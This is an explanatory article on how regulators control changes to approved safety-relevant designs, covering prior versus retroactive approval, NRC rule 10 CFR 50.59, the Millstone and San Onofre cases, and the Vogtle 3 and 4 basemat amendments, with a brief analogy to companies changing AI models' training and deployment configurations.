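# Approval before or after the work: changes to approved safety-relevant designs

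## What a deviation is and when approval can come

Regulators approve the designs of nuclear reactors, railway stations, tall blocks of flats and many medical devices before anyone may build or sell them. When a design later changes, perhaps because a supplier stops making a part or an owner wants more power from a reactor, somebody has to decide whether the approval still covers it. Engineers call the rules for this decision change control. The rules differ mainly in timing. Some require a reviewer's consent before the work starts, and others let the work go ahead and have the reviewer judge the result. Companies that retrain and reconfigure AI models after release now face the same choice.

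Suppose an inspector on a construction site checks the reinforcing steel for a foundation slab against the approved drawing. The drawing calls for thick bars, but they came late, so the crew has laid thinner ones closer together. The site engineer has done a rough calculation and thinks the slab will be just as strong. The concrete is due tomorrow morning. Before the pour, a crew could re-lay the bars in a few days. Afterward the bars will be hidden, and correcting them will mean breaking out the slab. The engineer may well be right about the strength, but the question is who has to agree with her, and whether they have to agree before the pour. A similar dispute over steel arose at Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in the US state of Georgia.

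### The terms

The **approved design** is the design, with its supporting analysis, that a regulator or other reviewer has accepted. The US nuclear regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), includes in the plant "as described" the evaluations showing that its parts will do their job. An engineer who leaves the slab's reinforcing bars unchanged but recalculates its strength by a method the regulator has not approved for that use may therefore need permission. For an AI model, the design has two parts. The **training configuration** is the data, compute, objectives and reward signals that the company uses to train the model. The **deployment configuration** is the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tools, permissions, safeguards, monitoring and user access that the company uses to run it.

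The **licensing basis** is the set of documents and conditions on which a nuclear licence rests, and against which the owner and regulator judge a change. Under the eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a new and optional rulebook for US reactors, it includes both what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued, such as orders and licences, and what the owner has submitted, such as its safety analysis report. The owner's descriptions are often less detailed than a site drawing. If the safety analysis report gives only the building code that the slab will meet, the thinner bars deviate from the drawing but may still lie within the licensing basis, in which case the regulator need not approve them. The crew still needs approval from the organisation that made the original design, or another that the owner designates,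 under the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, the quality rules for US nuclear plants.

A **deviation** is any difference, deliberate or accidental, between the approved design and what someone plans, builds or runs. Improvements are deviations too. For example, England's Building Safety Regulator, which oversees tall residential buildings, warns builders in its guidance *Making changes to a higher-risk building project* that a replacement product with a different fire rating may require notice even when the new rating is higher.

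In a **safety case**, the people responsible for a system argue step by step, from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular job in particular conditions. The safety case for the slab might argue that the building will stand in a given earthquake because the slab can carry a given load, and that the slab can carry that load because it contains steel of a given size and spacing. Swapping the bars makes the claim about the steel false. The building might still stand in that earthquake, but nobody has shown that it would, which is why reviewers care even about deviations that turn out to be harmless.

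A **hold point** is a stage that work may not pass until a named party has consented. *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, applies the term to steps in licensing at which the regulator requires more information. On a building site, an obvious place for a hold point is just before concrete is poured, because that is the last moment when a correction is cheap.

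### Planned changes and faults found afterwards

If the engineer had asked on Monday to use thinner bars, she would have been proposing a planned change, and a refusal would have meant waiting for the right steel. An inspector who finds the bars already in place has found a non-conformance, which is finished work that does not meet its requirement. International quality standards use a different term for the permission in each case, and the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces both definitions. ERA's *Deviation permit* defines a deviation permit as permission to depart from requirements before the product exists. Its *Concession* defines a concession as permission to use or release something that does not conform. Either one generally covers a limited quantity or period and a specific use, so the next slab has to follow the drawing again.

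On the evening before a concrete pour, a problem with the steel can be both a planned change and a discovered fault, because the steel is already wrong but the slab does not exist yet. It seems more useful to ask what the owner can still undo, and at what cost, than to argue over the label. But the label does affect incentives. A builder who expects a refusal can make the change quietly and let someone discover it later, when the reviewer will weigh the fault against the cost of demolition. Any rule on planned changes has to make that route less attractive than asking for approval.

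### The possible rules

The table lists the rules roughly from loosest to strictest, except for retroactive sign-off in the last row. A deviation gets retroactive sign-off when the other rules have failed or nobody has followed them.

| Rule | Who decides | When | Who bears the cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | Owner | Before the work; a reviewer sees the log only at an audit | Owner, if an auditor later objects |
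| Notification | Owner, unless the reviewer steps in | The reviewer hears before the work but need not reply | Owner, for whatever it has built since |
| Self-screening | Owner, under set criteria | Before the work; the reviewer learns from reports and inspections | Owner, possibly years later |
| Approval of a class in advance | Reviewer for the class, owner for each change | Before any of the changes | Owner, who loses a plan and has nothing to undo |
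| At-risk work | Reviewer | During or after the work, before use | Owner, who must undo the work |
| Prior approval of each change | Reviewer | Before the work | Owner, in delay and redesign |
| Retroactive sign-off | Reviewer | After the work, sometimes after years of use | Owner, and users who lose the facility or live with its limits |

The English building regime uses both **record only** and **notification**. A builder who swaps a product for one of the same or a higher specification and class records the swap in a change log. A builder who changes the number or size of openings for pipes in a wall must tell the regulator first, but may then start at once and keep building while answering the regulator's questions. If the regulator replies that the change needed full approval, the builder must stop, though some of the work may already be done.

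**Self-screening** is the owner's decision, under set criteria, on whether a change needs prior approval. The holder of a US operating licence checks a proposed change against eight criteria, including whether it would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident already analysed. If the change meets none of them and does not alter the licence's technical specifications, the owner may proceed. It must keep a written evaluation and report such changes to the NRC at least every 24 months. The owner therefore has a financial interest in the outcome of its own screening, and the regulator checks it afterwards. Other regimes also include some self-screening. In England, the builder first classifies a change as one to record, to notify or to submit for approval.

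**Approving a class of changes in advance** moves the reviewer's work to the start. The approved drawing for the slab could have listed permitted substitutions, with sizes and spacings, and the crew could then have swapped the bars at midnight without further consent. Under the 2026 reactor rulebook, an owner may change procedures or organisation without prior approval if the change conforms to a programme the NRC has already approved and needs neither an exemption nor a change to the technical specifications. US medical regulators use a **predetermined change control plan**, which is approved with a product and lists future changes the maker may carry out without a new application. Advance approval covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Permitted changes can also add up, and the eCFR rulebook requires owners to report the cumulative effect of all their changes on safety margins.

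**At-risk work** may proceed while approval is pending, but the owner must undo it if approval is refused. The idea rests on a distinction the NRC made for operating plants in 1999 between installing a changed component and using it. Before receiving the licence amendment, an owner could install and test the component if the installation and testing did not themselves need approval, but could not operate the plant with it.

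The NRC staff's draft *Guidance for Changes During Construction for New Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) extends this to plants under construction. The owner may build to the changed design if it applies to the NRC within 45 days of approving that design and starting work. If the NRC refuses, the owner must build what the safety analysis report describes. The owner may not certify that the affected system has passed its required inspections and tests until the NRC has approved the change, which in effect puts a hold point at the end of the work. The 2026 rulebook contains the same 45-day limit. Under an older route, the owner first asks whether the NRC objects to work starting. A "no objection" answer does not promise approval, and the licence condition explicitly requires the owner to return the plant to its licensing basis after a denial. Before that, the NRC held that its rules did not provide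 for at-risk changes during construction.

The argument for the looser position is that a plant without fuel poses no immediate nuclear danger. That seems right as far as radiation goes, but building first can still affect the later decision, because both sides know that a refusal costs much more once three storeys of wall stand on the slab. At-risk work therefore suits a pump better than a foundation. The draft guide is also part of a larger programme, set off by an executive order of May 2025, that is far from settled. In September the NRC was still only proposing its general overhaul of reactor rules (gHale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

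**Prior approval** is consent that a reviewer must give before the owner carries out a change. In England, a change to the structural design of a higher-risk building needs prior approval. If the thinner bars amount to such a change, the builder must stop the related work, apply, and wait up to six weeks, or longer if the builder agrees to an extension. The regulator can also approve part of an application and hold the rest until the builder has met a requirement. Nothing needs demolishing after a refusal, but every change causes idle time, including the many that were fine. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often a late review would have found a problem and how much the repair would have cost.

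Owners who need prior approval will often plead urgency. Under the 2026 rulebook, the NRC may amend an operating reactor's licence without first inviting public comment if delay would shut the reactor down or cut its output and the change raises no significant new hazard. The NRC must still make its decision before the change takes effect, and it will not use this faster route if the owner created the emergency by applying late. By that standard, a builder who says the concrete is due tomorrow has a weak case, because the builder chose the date.

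### When the reviewer arrives late

**Retroactive sign-off** is approval granted after the owner has carried out the change. The reviewer has poorer evidence because she can no longer count the reinforcing bars directly and must rely on photographs, delivery notes, scans and drilled cores. She can choose one of three outcomes.

She can accept the slab as built if analysis shows that the steel actually in it is enough. Somebody must then correct the documents, or the next engineer to alter the building will rely on steel that is not there. Inspection guidance from the NRC (2015) treated such a correction as a distinct form of corrective action, a change to the licensing basis "to accept an as-found condition".

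She can require strengthening or limits on use, such as a thicker slab, a lower permitted load, or running a machine below its rated power. Or she can order removal, which restores the approved design and needs the least new analysis. That makes removal the easiest outcome to justify in writing, but it is usually the most expensive and not always the safest, since breaking out a slab under a half-finished structure is hazardous.

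Manufacturers call much the same choices use-as-is, repair and scrap. An aerospace quality clause, *Control of Nonconforming Outputs*, requires the design organisation or people with its delegated authority to approve use-as-is or repair, so the workshop that made the faulty part cannot approve either on its own. The customer must also agree if the item departs from the contract.

The facility may be in use during the review, so someone has to decide whether it can stay in use. At US reactors, under the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a senior reactor operator decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the equipment, in its newly discovered state, can still perform its safety function. This standard is less than certainty, but the operator must answer yes or no and cannot leave the question undetermined. A yes does not end the process. Older NRC guidance had owners justify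 continued operation or put the plant in a safe condition, and correct the fault promptly in either case.

### The penalty is a separate decision

A slab's safety is a separate question from whether the builder broke the rules. A crew may lay sound steel without permission, or follow a faulty drawing exactly. A reviewer who has sound concrete torn out as a punishment wastes the concrete and adds risk. One who drops the penalty because the slab passed its tests teaches builders that asking permission is optional. A reviewer who decides the two questions separately can accept the slab and still fine the builder.

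The separation has a limit, because the breach is evidence about how reliable the site's records are. The people who swapped the bars without telling anyone may also have filled in the inspection sheets that a late review depends on. A reviewer can therefore reasonably demand drilled cores from that site, even if she would accept photographs from another. The cores cost the builder money, but she asks for them because she knows less about the slab.

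## Operating reactors in the United States: the owner decides whether approval is needed

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a federal rule dating from 1962, the owner of a US nuclear plant may make many changes to a running reactor without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Owners screen their own changes against the rule's criteria, which now number eight. NRC staff reviewed the arrangement in the 1990s and found it broadly sound. The best-known case against it came later, at San Onofre in California, where new steam generators wore prematurely and both reactors closed permanently.

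### From a proposed change to a decision

In its 1999 notice of the current rule, the NRC gave the example of an owner who wants to fit a different make of bearing in a safety pump. The plant's safety analysis report may not mention the bearings, but it does describe what the pump must do, so the owner has to check whether the new bearings could affect that.

The owner's engineer first checks whether another rule already governs the work. Ordinary maintenance falls outside 50.59. According to the NRC's 2001 inspection guidance, maintenance returns the plant to the same configuration as before, so replacing bearings with identical ones would count as maintenance. A temporary alteration that supports maintenance also falls outside 50.59, unless the owner expects to leave it in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power.

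Next, the engineer screens the change by asking whether it could harm a design function, the way operators perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function works. If the change has no effect on these, or only a good one, the process stops there. Harm can be indirect, as when a new motor heats a room that contains unrelated cables. The NRC warned its inspectors that an owner who only searches the safety analysis report for the component's name may miss such effects.

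If the engineer cannot rule out harm, she writes an evaluation against eight criteria. She can skip this step if the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, because the owner then needs a licence amendment anyway. The table restates the eCFR criteria in plain words. The comments draw mainly on the 1999 notice, except for the example in row 6, which is an illustration.

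| | The owner needs prior approval if the change would... | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent | The increase must be discernible, and the change must be its cause |
| 2 | make equipment important to safety more than minimally likelier to malfunction | Stressing a pipe beyond its code limit counts; swapping a motor-operated valve for an air-operated one usually does not |
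| 3 | raise the radiation dose from an analysed accident more than minimally | Doses to control room staff count, as well as doses off site |
| 4 | raise the dose from an analysed malfunction more than minimally | One example is the failure of a waste tank |
| 5 | make a new type of accident possible | There is no "minimal" allowance |
| 6 | let equipment important to safety malfunction with a new result | A pump that could previously only stop might now also flood its room |
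| 7 | exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Such barriers include the metal cladding around the fuel |
| 8 | depart from an analysis method in the report | The owner may still adjust a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or switch to one that the NRC has approved for that use |

Owners cannot use an improvement on one criterion to offset a worse result on another. A change that makes an accident more likely but less severe still needs approval if the increase in frequency is more than minimal. An owner may evaluate changes together when they depend on each other, but may not combine separate changes and use a cautious one to obscure the risk of another.

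If the change meets any criterion, the owner must obtain a licence amendment before putting the change into effect. Outsiders can object to the amendment. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, contested amendment cases usually run on a 12-month schedule under hearing rules that the NRC published in November 2026, though some routine types go faster.

If the change meets none of the criteria, the owner can go ahead without NRC approval. It must keep its written reasons until the licence ends if the change is to the plant, or for five years if it is to procedures. The NRC may not learn of the change until two years after the work, when the owner's regular report is due.

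### How much is minimal?

For accident frequency and equipment malfunctions, the NRC has relied on engineering judgement without requiring owners to calculate anything. Radiation doses are easier to quantify. The NRC proposed three definitions of a minimal increase in dose, and most commenters preferred 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory guideline. The 2001 inspection guidance also uses a 10% allowance.

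Suppose the calculated dose is 5 units and the guideline is 25. The gap is 20, and one change may add a tenth of it, or 2 units, which brings the dose to 7. The owner has to judge the next change against the plant as it now stands, so the gap is 18 and the allowance is 1.8. The allowance shrinks each time, so the dose never reaches the guideline. But ten changes that each used the full allowance would raise the dose from 5 to about 18 without any application to the NRC. An owner is unlikely to do this, but a reviewer who sees only individual changes can lose track of the total.

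### Millstone and the 1999 revision

Before 1999, an owner needed approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if the probability or consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction "may be increased", if it might create a new type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced a margin of safety on which the technical specifications were based.

In 1995 the NRC recognised that Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been refuelling in a way that fell outside the analysis and assumptions in its safety analysis report. The discovery raised doubts about the whole system that let owners make changes without approval, and NRC staff began to review it. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, reported the results to the commissioners. The staff had found problems with only a small subset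 of the changes that owners evaluated. Most of the trouble came from unclear wording, which the staff and the owners read differently.

The words "may be increased" caused one of the main disagreements. NRC staff held that a change needed approval if it was uncertain whether it made an accident more likely. Many owners used a 1989 industry guide that was more permissive in places. In particular, it allowed some changes without approval even though they raised the calculated dose above the figure in the safety analysis report. The staff considered the guide generally sound but thought it conflicted with the rule on this point, and warned that owners who followed it could face enforcement action.

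Millstone also drew attention to the reports that owners judged their changes against. The NRC had not enforced its requirement that owners keep these reports up to date. A plant could therefore contain equipment that its owner had added years earlier and never described in the report, and later changes to that equipment might escape the rule.

The revised rule replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". In the 1999 notice, the NRC argued that the strict reading had burdened the industry with no clear safety benefit. When it first licensed the plants, it had used conservative dose limits and sorted accidents into broad classes, such as those likely to happen more than once and those not expected in a plant's lifetime. A very small increase could therefore not have changed its decision to license them. This argument is convincing for a single change but weaker for a long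 series of changes, for the reason given above.

The NRC dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because it led people to confuse whether a change is safe with whether it needs NRC approval. A safe change can still need approval, because the owner's evaluation determines only whether the NRC must review the change before it is made. Thompson had made the same point two years earlier, describing 50.59 as a regulatory threshold rather than a test of safety.

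The revision was stricter in one respect, because it stated explicitly that altering an analysis counts as a change to the plant, even if nobody touches the equipment. Otherwise an owner could adopt a more favourable analysis, update its report, and then make a physical change without the approval it would have needed under the old analysis. The 1999 rule thus responded to Millstone by letting owners make more small changes without approval, while giving them less room to argue about what counted as a change.

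### Emergencies, and faults already in the plant

In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) allows operators to take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification without waiting for NRC approval. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and no adequate alternative within the licence may be immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the action first, so there is still prior approval from someone on site. The owner must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at most.

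The exception is narrow. An owner could not use it to install a substitute part just because the right one was late. It also covers only the emergency, so an owner who wants to keep the new arrangement afterwards has to evaluate it like any other proposed change.

When an owner discovers a fault already present in its plant, which the NRC calls a de facto change, nobody can approve it beforehand. In the 1999 notice, the NRC accepted that prior approval must have a special meaning in such cases. The NRC has to agree to the resolution before the owner closes the issue. This amounts to retroactive sign-off, with a hold point before closure.

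Thompson's 1997 paper set out how the staff thought this should work. An owner that repairs the fault at the first suitable opportunity, such as the next sufficiently long outage, needs no evaluation under 50.59. If the owner lets that opportunity pass, the staff would conclude that it has decided to leave the fault in place and must evaluate it promptly. If the fault turns out to need approval, a running plant could normally keep operating, provided that the necessary equipment still works and the owner applies for an amendment within days. A shut-down plant could not restart until the owner repaired the fault or the NRC approved it.

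Treating the two plants differently seems sensible, because shutting down a reactor is costly and carries some risk, whereas keeping one shut is easier to justify. But this favours an owner that discovers a fault while its reactor is running over one that discovers the same fault during an outage.

### San Onofre

San Onofre's Units 2 and 3 were pressurised water reactors. In these reactors, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin metal tubes inside a steam generator, and clean water outside the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine. A hole in a tube lets radioactive water into the clean water.

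Southern California Edison, the station's majority owner and operator, replaced the steam generators in Unit 2 starting in 2009 and in Unit 3 starting in 2010. It evaluated the replacement under 50.59, concluded that it did not need a licence amendment, and went ahead without prior NRC review.

At the end of January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 developed a small leak. Inspections then found premature wear in the new steam generators of both units, and tubes in Unit 3 failed pressure tests. According to the NRC, Unit 2's tubes had run for the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power and Unit 3's for about one, whereas owners normally expect steam generators to last for decades. The NRC later blamed the wear on vibration caused by changes to the generators' design, World Nuclear News reported in *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

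The NRC placed the San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station (SONGS) under special oversight and planned a public meeting before any decision on restart. Edison submitted a licence amendment request in April 2013. The company decided to retire both units permanently before the NRC had finished its reviews, according to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*.

### Did Edison need an amendment?

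People who examined the case disagreed about this. In May 2012 Senator Barbara Boxer, who chaired the Senate environment committee, asked the NRC how it would determine whether the replacement had required an amendment, and requested its records on the matter. The NRC (2012) replied in June that it was re-examining the case.

Edison argued that it had followed the rule, citing an NRC inspection report from after the leak. The inspectors found that Edison had appropriately reviewed the design changes under 50.59, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*. However, this finding was about the process, and a company can complete an evaluation properly using a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

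The critics made two separate arguments. One petitioner told the NRC in April 2013 that Edison had known of defects in the design when it carried out its 50.59 evaluations. If that were true, the evaluations would have been dishonest, or at least negligent, but it remains an allegation. The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the NRC should require an amendment before Unit 2 restarted, because Unit 2's generators had the same design errors and failure mechanisms as those in Unit 3. This argument did not depend on what Edison had known in 2009, because by 2012 the tubes were known to be wearing, and a plant in that condition was no longer the one the NRC had licensed.

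The NRC's internal Inspector General examined the agency's part in the case, partly in response to questions from Congress and public interest groups. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (Bell, 2014) describes the inquiry, in which investigators asked NRC officials whether the replacement had needed an amendment. A former deputy administrator of the NRC region that covers San Onofre said that Edison should have requested one. The inquiry also identified three issues with the NRC's oversight of the 50.59 process.

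NRC staff considered these issues in a wider review of lessons from San Onofre. The NRC (2015) announced 17 actions from that review, including some to better ensure that owners comply with 50.59 and to identify potential design problems earlier. It presented them as improvements to tools that already worked. The NRC thus responded mainly by improving how it supervises self-screening, and left the eight criteria unchanged.

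### Would prior review have caught the fault?

According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the former deputy administrator told investigators that the NRC might have discovered the design's fundamental flaw if it had required an amendment. His opinion deserves some weight because of his position, but he offered it after the failure, when people already knew where to look, and he said only that a review might have found the flaw.

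Whether an NRC review would have caught the problem depends largely on why Edison's own evaluation missed it. If the company believed that the tubes would not vibrate, its engineers could have gone through the criteria on malfunctions and accidents and found no reason to apply for an amendment. An NRC reviewer who accepted the same vibration calculation would have reached the same conclusion. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have had to question the calculation, run an independent one, or ask for tests. Reviewers sometimes take these steps, but an amendment does not guarantee them.

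If the petitioner was right and Edison knew of defects, prior review looks much more useful. The company would have had to describe the design to the NRC, with penalties for leaving things out, and outsiders could have sought a hearing. Even an honest owner might check its own analysis more carefully if it expected a specialist to read it before the purchase than if it expected an inspector to sample it years later.

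San Onofre also shows that the criteria don't consider how hard a change would be to undo. All eight concern its effect on accidents, equipment, barriers or analysis methods. Replacing a small valve and replacing a steam generator can both go ahead without prior approval, although an owner can replace an unsatisfactory valve at the next outage. By the time the NRC was looking closely at San Onofre's steam generators, Edison's main options were to repair them, run them at reduced power, replace them again or close the plant.

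There is therefore a reasonable case for requiring approval before any large change that is difficult to reverse, even when the owner expects no loss of safety. Prior review might well have missed this flaw, but the flaw led to the loss of two reactors. Few changes put that much at risk, so few extra reviews would be needed. Against this, owners might put off replacing worn equipment to avoid the application, which could also reduce safety. The San Onofre case alone does not show how often that would happen.

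### The July 2026 proposal

The NRC now proposes to let owners decide more for themselves. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, part of the overhaul the president ordered in 2025, contains two amendments to 50.59.

The first concerns criteria 1 and 2, on the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. An owner could show that an increase is minimal by using a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model that combines the chances of individual failures to estimate how often a plant would suffer a serious accident. The usual outputs are core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor core, and large early release frequency, the expected rate of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early on. For instance, an owner's model might estimate that a new pump raises core damage frequency from 20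 to 20.4 events per million years of reactor operation. The owner could use that small rise as evidence that the change was minimal.

The model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted it in an earlier application. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). The other six criteria would remain, and owners could keep using engineering judgement.

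In 1999 the NRC rejected a similar idea. Commenters wanted to use numerical thresholds from its guidance on risk, but the NRC had written that guidance for changes that its own staff would review. It now argues that the models have matured and can reveal weaknesses that traditional analysis misses. Numbers would also make different owners' decisions more consistent, which was the aim of the 1999 revision.

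The argument has merit for familiar equipment. The models work less well for new designs because they rely on estimates of how often things fail. If an analyst had assumed that San Onofre's new tubes would fail about as rarely as other plants' tubes, the model would have shown almost no increase in risk. Requiring the model to cover the change does not fully solve this problem, because an analyst can include only known failure mechanisms.

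The second amendment concerns criterion 8, on analysis methods. At present, an owner that wants to use a new method generally needs a licence amendment, unless the NRC has already approved the method for that purpose. The NRC says this discourages owners from adopting better tools, and that many safety analysis reports still rely on old methods that more realistic modern simulations could replace. The NRC would instead approve an owner's programme for establishing that its models are credible, and the owner could then change a method without applying again.

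Such a programme would combine verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, validation, which compares its predictions with measurements, and uncertainty quantification, which estimates how far wrong the predictions might be. The NRC would have to approve the programme separately for each method, because it considers the physics of different reactors too varied for a single generic process. The NRC cites as a precedent the US Food and Drug Administration, which issued guidance on the credibility of models in 2023. It expects the greatest benefit for new types of reactor, whose owners could refine their models as operating data came in.

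This approves a class of changes in advance, so the quality of the result would depend heavily on how strict the approved programmes were. The danger is the same one the NRC feared in 1999, that an owner could choose a more favourable analysis and then use it to justify a physical change. In 1997 its staff had a simple safeguard, which was to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the change. If an owner alters the method and the plant together, an apparent improvement may come from the software. Requiring the same comparison would be a useful condition for the NRC to include in the programmes.

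The proposal does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. The NRC unveiled it on 1 July, published it on 16 July and took comments until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). In September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the first final rules would come out between the end of 2026 and early 2027, with others later in 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). In October the NRC finalized a separate rule on reusing data from government reactor projects, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It finalized the hearing rules in November. Until the NRC adopts the July proposal, owners must continue to apply the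 eight criteria as they stand.

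## Vogtle 3 and 4: building while the approval is pending

The owner of a running reactor can often fit a change into its next outage, but on a construction site a week's wait for approval can idle a crew and delay all the work that follows. Much of the recent US experience with this problem comes from Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only two reactors to have gone from licence to commercial operation under Part 52, the NRC's newer licensing rules. Georgia Power owned the largest share of them, and its sister company Southern Nuclear dealt with the NRC.

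### Why a site change becomes a licence amendment

Under the traditional process, a utility first gets a permit to build a reactor and later a separate licence to run it. Part 52, which the NRC issued in 1989, moves most of the decisions to the start. A reactor vendor submits a design, and the NRC certifies it by writing it into federal regulations. The certified design used at Vogtle is Westinghouse's AP1000. A utility then applies for a combined licence, which covers both building and running the plant, and refers to the certified design in its application. NRC staff do not review the certified parts again, and opponents cannot contest them in the licence hearing.

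This gives the utility more certainty but less freedom to change the design. The design is now part of a regulation and a licence, so an engineer who wants to depart from it may need the NRC to alter one or both. The NRC divides the design documents into tiers, and how much approval she needs depends on which tier contains the detail she wants to change.

Tier 1 holds the main design descriptions and the inspections, tests and acceptance criteria that the owner must meet to show that it has built the approved plant. A departure from Tier 1 requires an exemption from the regulations, and a change to one of the tests requires a licence amendment as well. Tier 2 holds the finer detail, and owners screen their own changes to it against criteria modelled on 50.59. The NRC created a category between the two, written as Tier 2 with an asterisk and here called Tier 2-star, for details that it wanted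 to keep out of Tier 1 but still control. Any departure from Tier 2-star, however small, needs a licence amendment.

The AP1000 documents contain more Tier 2-star material than the NRC thinks it would designate today. One entire document was Tier 2-star, so Southern Nuclear needed a licence amendment to edit the document's bibliography. The NRC issued nearly 200 amendments for the two reactors during construction, more than one a month.

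### The basemat

The basemat is a slab of reinforced concrete six feet thick, about 40 feet below ground. It supports the reactor's containment vessel, the shield building around it and the adjacent auxiliary building. The NRC issued the combined licence on 10 February 2012, and crews began laying reinforcing steel for Unit 3's basemat the same month. In March the NRC concluded that the contractor's design for the steel did not conform to the certified design, and the work stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *Vogtle making good progress despite delay*.

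The disagreement was about how firmly the concrete would hold the ends of the bars. A reinforcing bar may pull out before it reaches its full strength unless enough of its length is embedded in concrete. The American Concrete Institute's code for nuclear structures, which the licence incorporates, sets the required length. The code allows a shorter length where a slab contains more steel than it needs, and NRC inspectors held that the designers had used this allowance inappropriately. The code also required the bars to reach full strength at the face of the supporting wall, and the inspectors found that some did not.

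According to the NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3 2Q/2012 Performance Summary* (2012), the inspectors recorded a violation on 7 May and rated it of very low safety significance because the error did not impair the function of the basemat or the buildings on it. They still did not treat it as trivial, because the steel departed from the approved design, nobody had reconciled the two, and the owner would eventually have to certify that they matched. They also noted that the owner had not shown that it followed a systematic process for making design changes.

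Southern Nuclear answered the notice of violation on 18 June, promising either to show that a revised design met the licensing basis or to apply for an amendment. On 3 July it chose the first option. In *Basemat Reinforcement Design Fully Meets the UFSAR*, Pierce (2012), the company's regulatory affairs director, argued that the bars reached full strength through a hook and a straight vertical length together, as a figure in the safety analysis report showed. He concluded that no amendment was necessary and asked the NRC to respond within 30 days.

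Four weeks later the company applied for an amendment after all. "Following an inspection and extended discussion", it accepted that the bottom layers of steel did not meet the code with the concrete strength in the certified design. It proposed to keep the steel arrangement and use stronger concrete, which grips the bars better and so allows them to be anchored over a shorter length. The specified strength would rise from 4,000 to 5,000 pounds per square inch. That figure was Tier 2-star information, so the company needed the NRC's approval even to raise it. The NRC allowed crews to resume laying steel in early August. At that point Georgia Power expected to receive the amendment and pour the concrete in October.

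The halt lasted about five months, but the NRC's decision on the restart took only days. Most of the time went into establishing whether there was a deviation and how to resolve it. A faster permit process would have saved little time unless the company had applied earlier.

The available figures do not show how much the halt cost. In August 2012 Georgia Power moved the expected start dates from April 2016 and April 2017 to November of the same years, blaming delays in getting full approval of the AP1000 design documents. Its projected cost rose from $6.1 billion to $6.2 billion, and it did not expect the new dates to affect the cost of the plant. Nothing in the company's explanation supports attributing that increase of about $100 million to the halt.

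In September inspectors also found that the contractor had accepted reinforcing steel for the nuclear island (the basemat and the buildings on it) that did not conform to the approved design. They again rated the finding of very low significance, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3 3Q/2012 Performance Summary* (2012). In January 2013 Southern Nuclear was still asking to change the basemat. One request concerned the details of the shear reinforcement, which stops a slab from cracking diagonally near its supports (Whitley, *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)*, 2013), and another its spacing (Southern Nuclear, *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)*, 2013). Georgia Power announced in March 2013 that construction of the reactor had begun, according to a timeline by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

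### The preliminary amendment request, step by step

The August restart relied on a procedure that the NRC had set out in staff guidance, COL-ISG-025, and written into the licence as a condition. The NRC dates the guidance to July 2015, but Southern Nuclear cited a version of it in 2012. The procedure is voluntary, and an owner that does not use it waits for the amendment.

On 1 August 2012 Southern Nuclear sent the NRC a full application for a licence amendment on the basemat, along with a much shorter preliminary amendment request. Pierce (2012) submitted the shorter form, *Preliminary Amendment Request (PAR)*, under oath. It described the change, the reason for it, and its effects on the schedule and on the tests the finished plant must pass. It also gave the company's view that the change created no significant hazard and needed no environmental study. For example, the company argued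 that stronger concrete would barely alter how the buildings moved in an earthquake, because the weight and density assumed in the analysis stayed the same. Crews were due to resume work on 6 August, so the company asked for an answer by that date.

NRC staff first decide whether the full application contains enough information to be accepted for detailed review. They then check that the short form describes the same change as the application and deals adequately with hazards, the environment and the required tests. If so, they send a letter saying that they have no objection to the work going ahead. The detailed technical review, in which engineers examine whether the changed design is sound, continues separately.

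Two later letters show how this worked. In January 2014, Southern Nuclear wanted to set the first ring of Unit 3's lower containment vessel in place while the NRC reviewed a change to the heat conductivity of a coating. The company had to send a further letter explaining how the coating related to the ring, and the NRC replied after 29 days (Akstulewicz, *Notice of No Objection for Preliminary Amendment Request*, 2014). In July 2016, the company wanted to finish the joints between floors and walls in the auxiliary building, including pouring the concrete. The NRC replied nine days after the final version of the request, which had replaced two earlier versions (NRC, *Notice of No Objection for Preliminary Amendment Request*, 2016).

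Neither letter was an approval. In both cases, Southern Nuclear acknowledged that it would have to undo the work if the NRC refused the amendment, which for the floors could have meant breaking out concrete the NRC had allowed it to pour.

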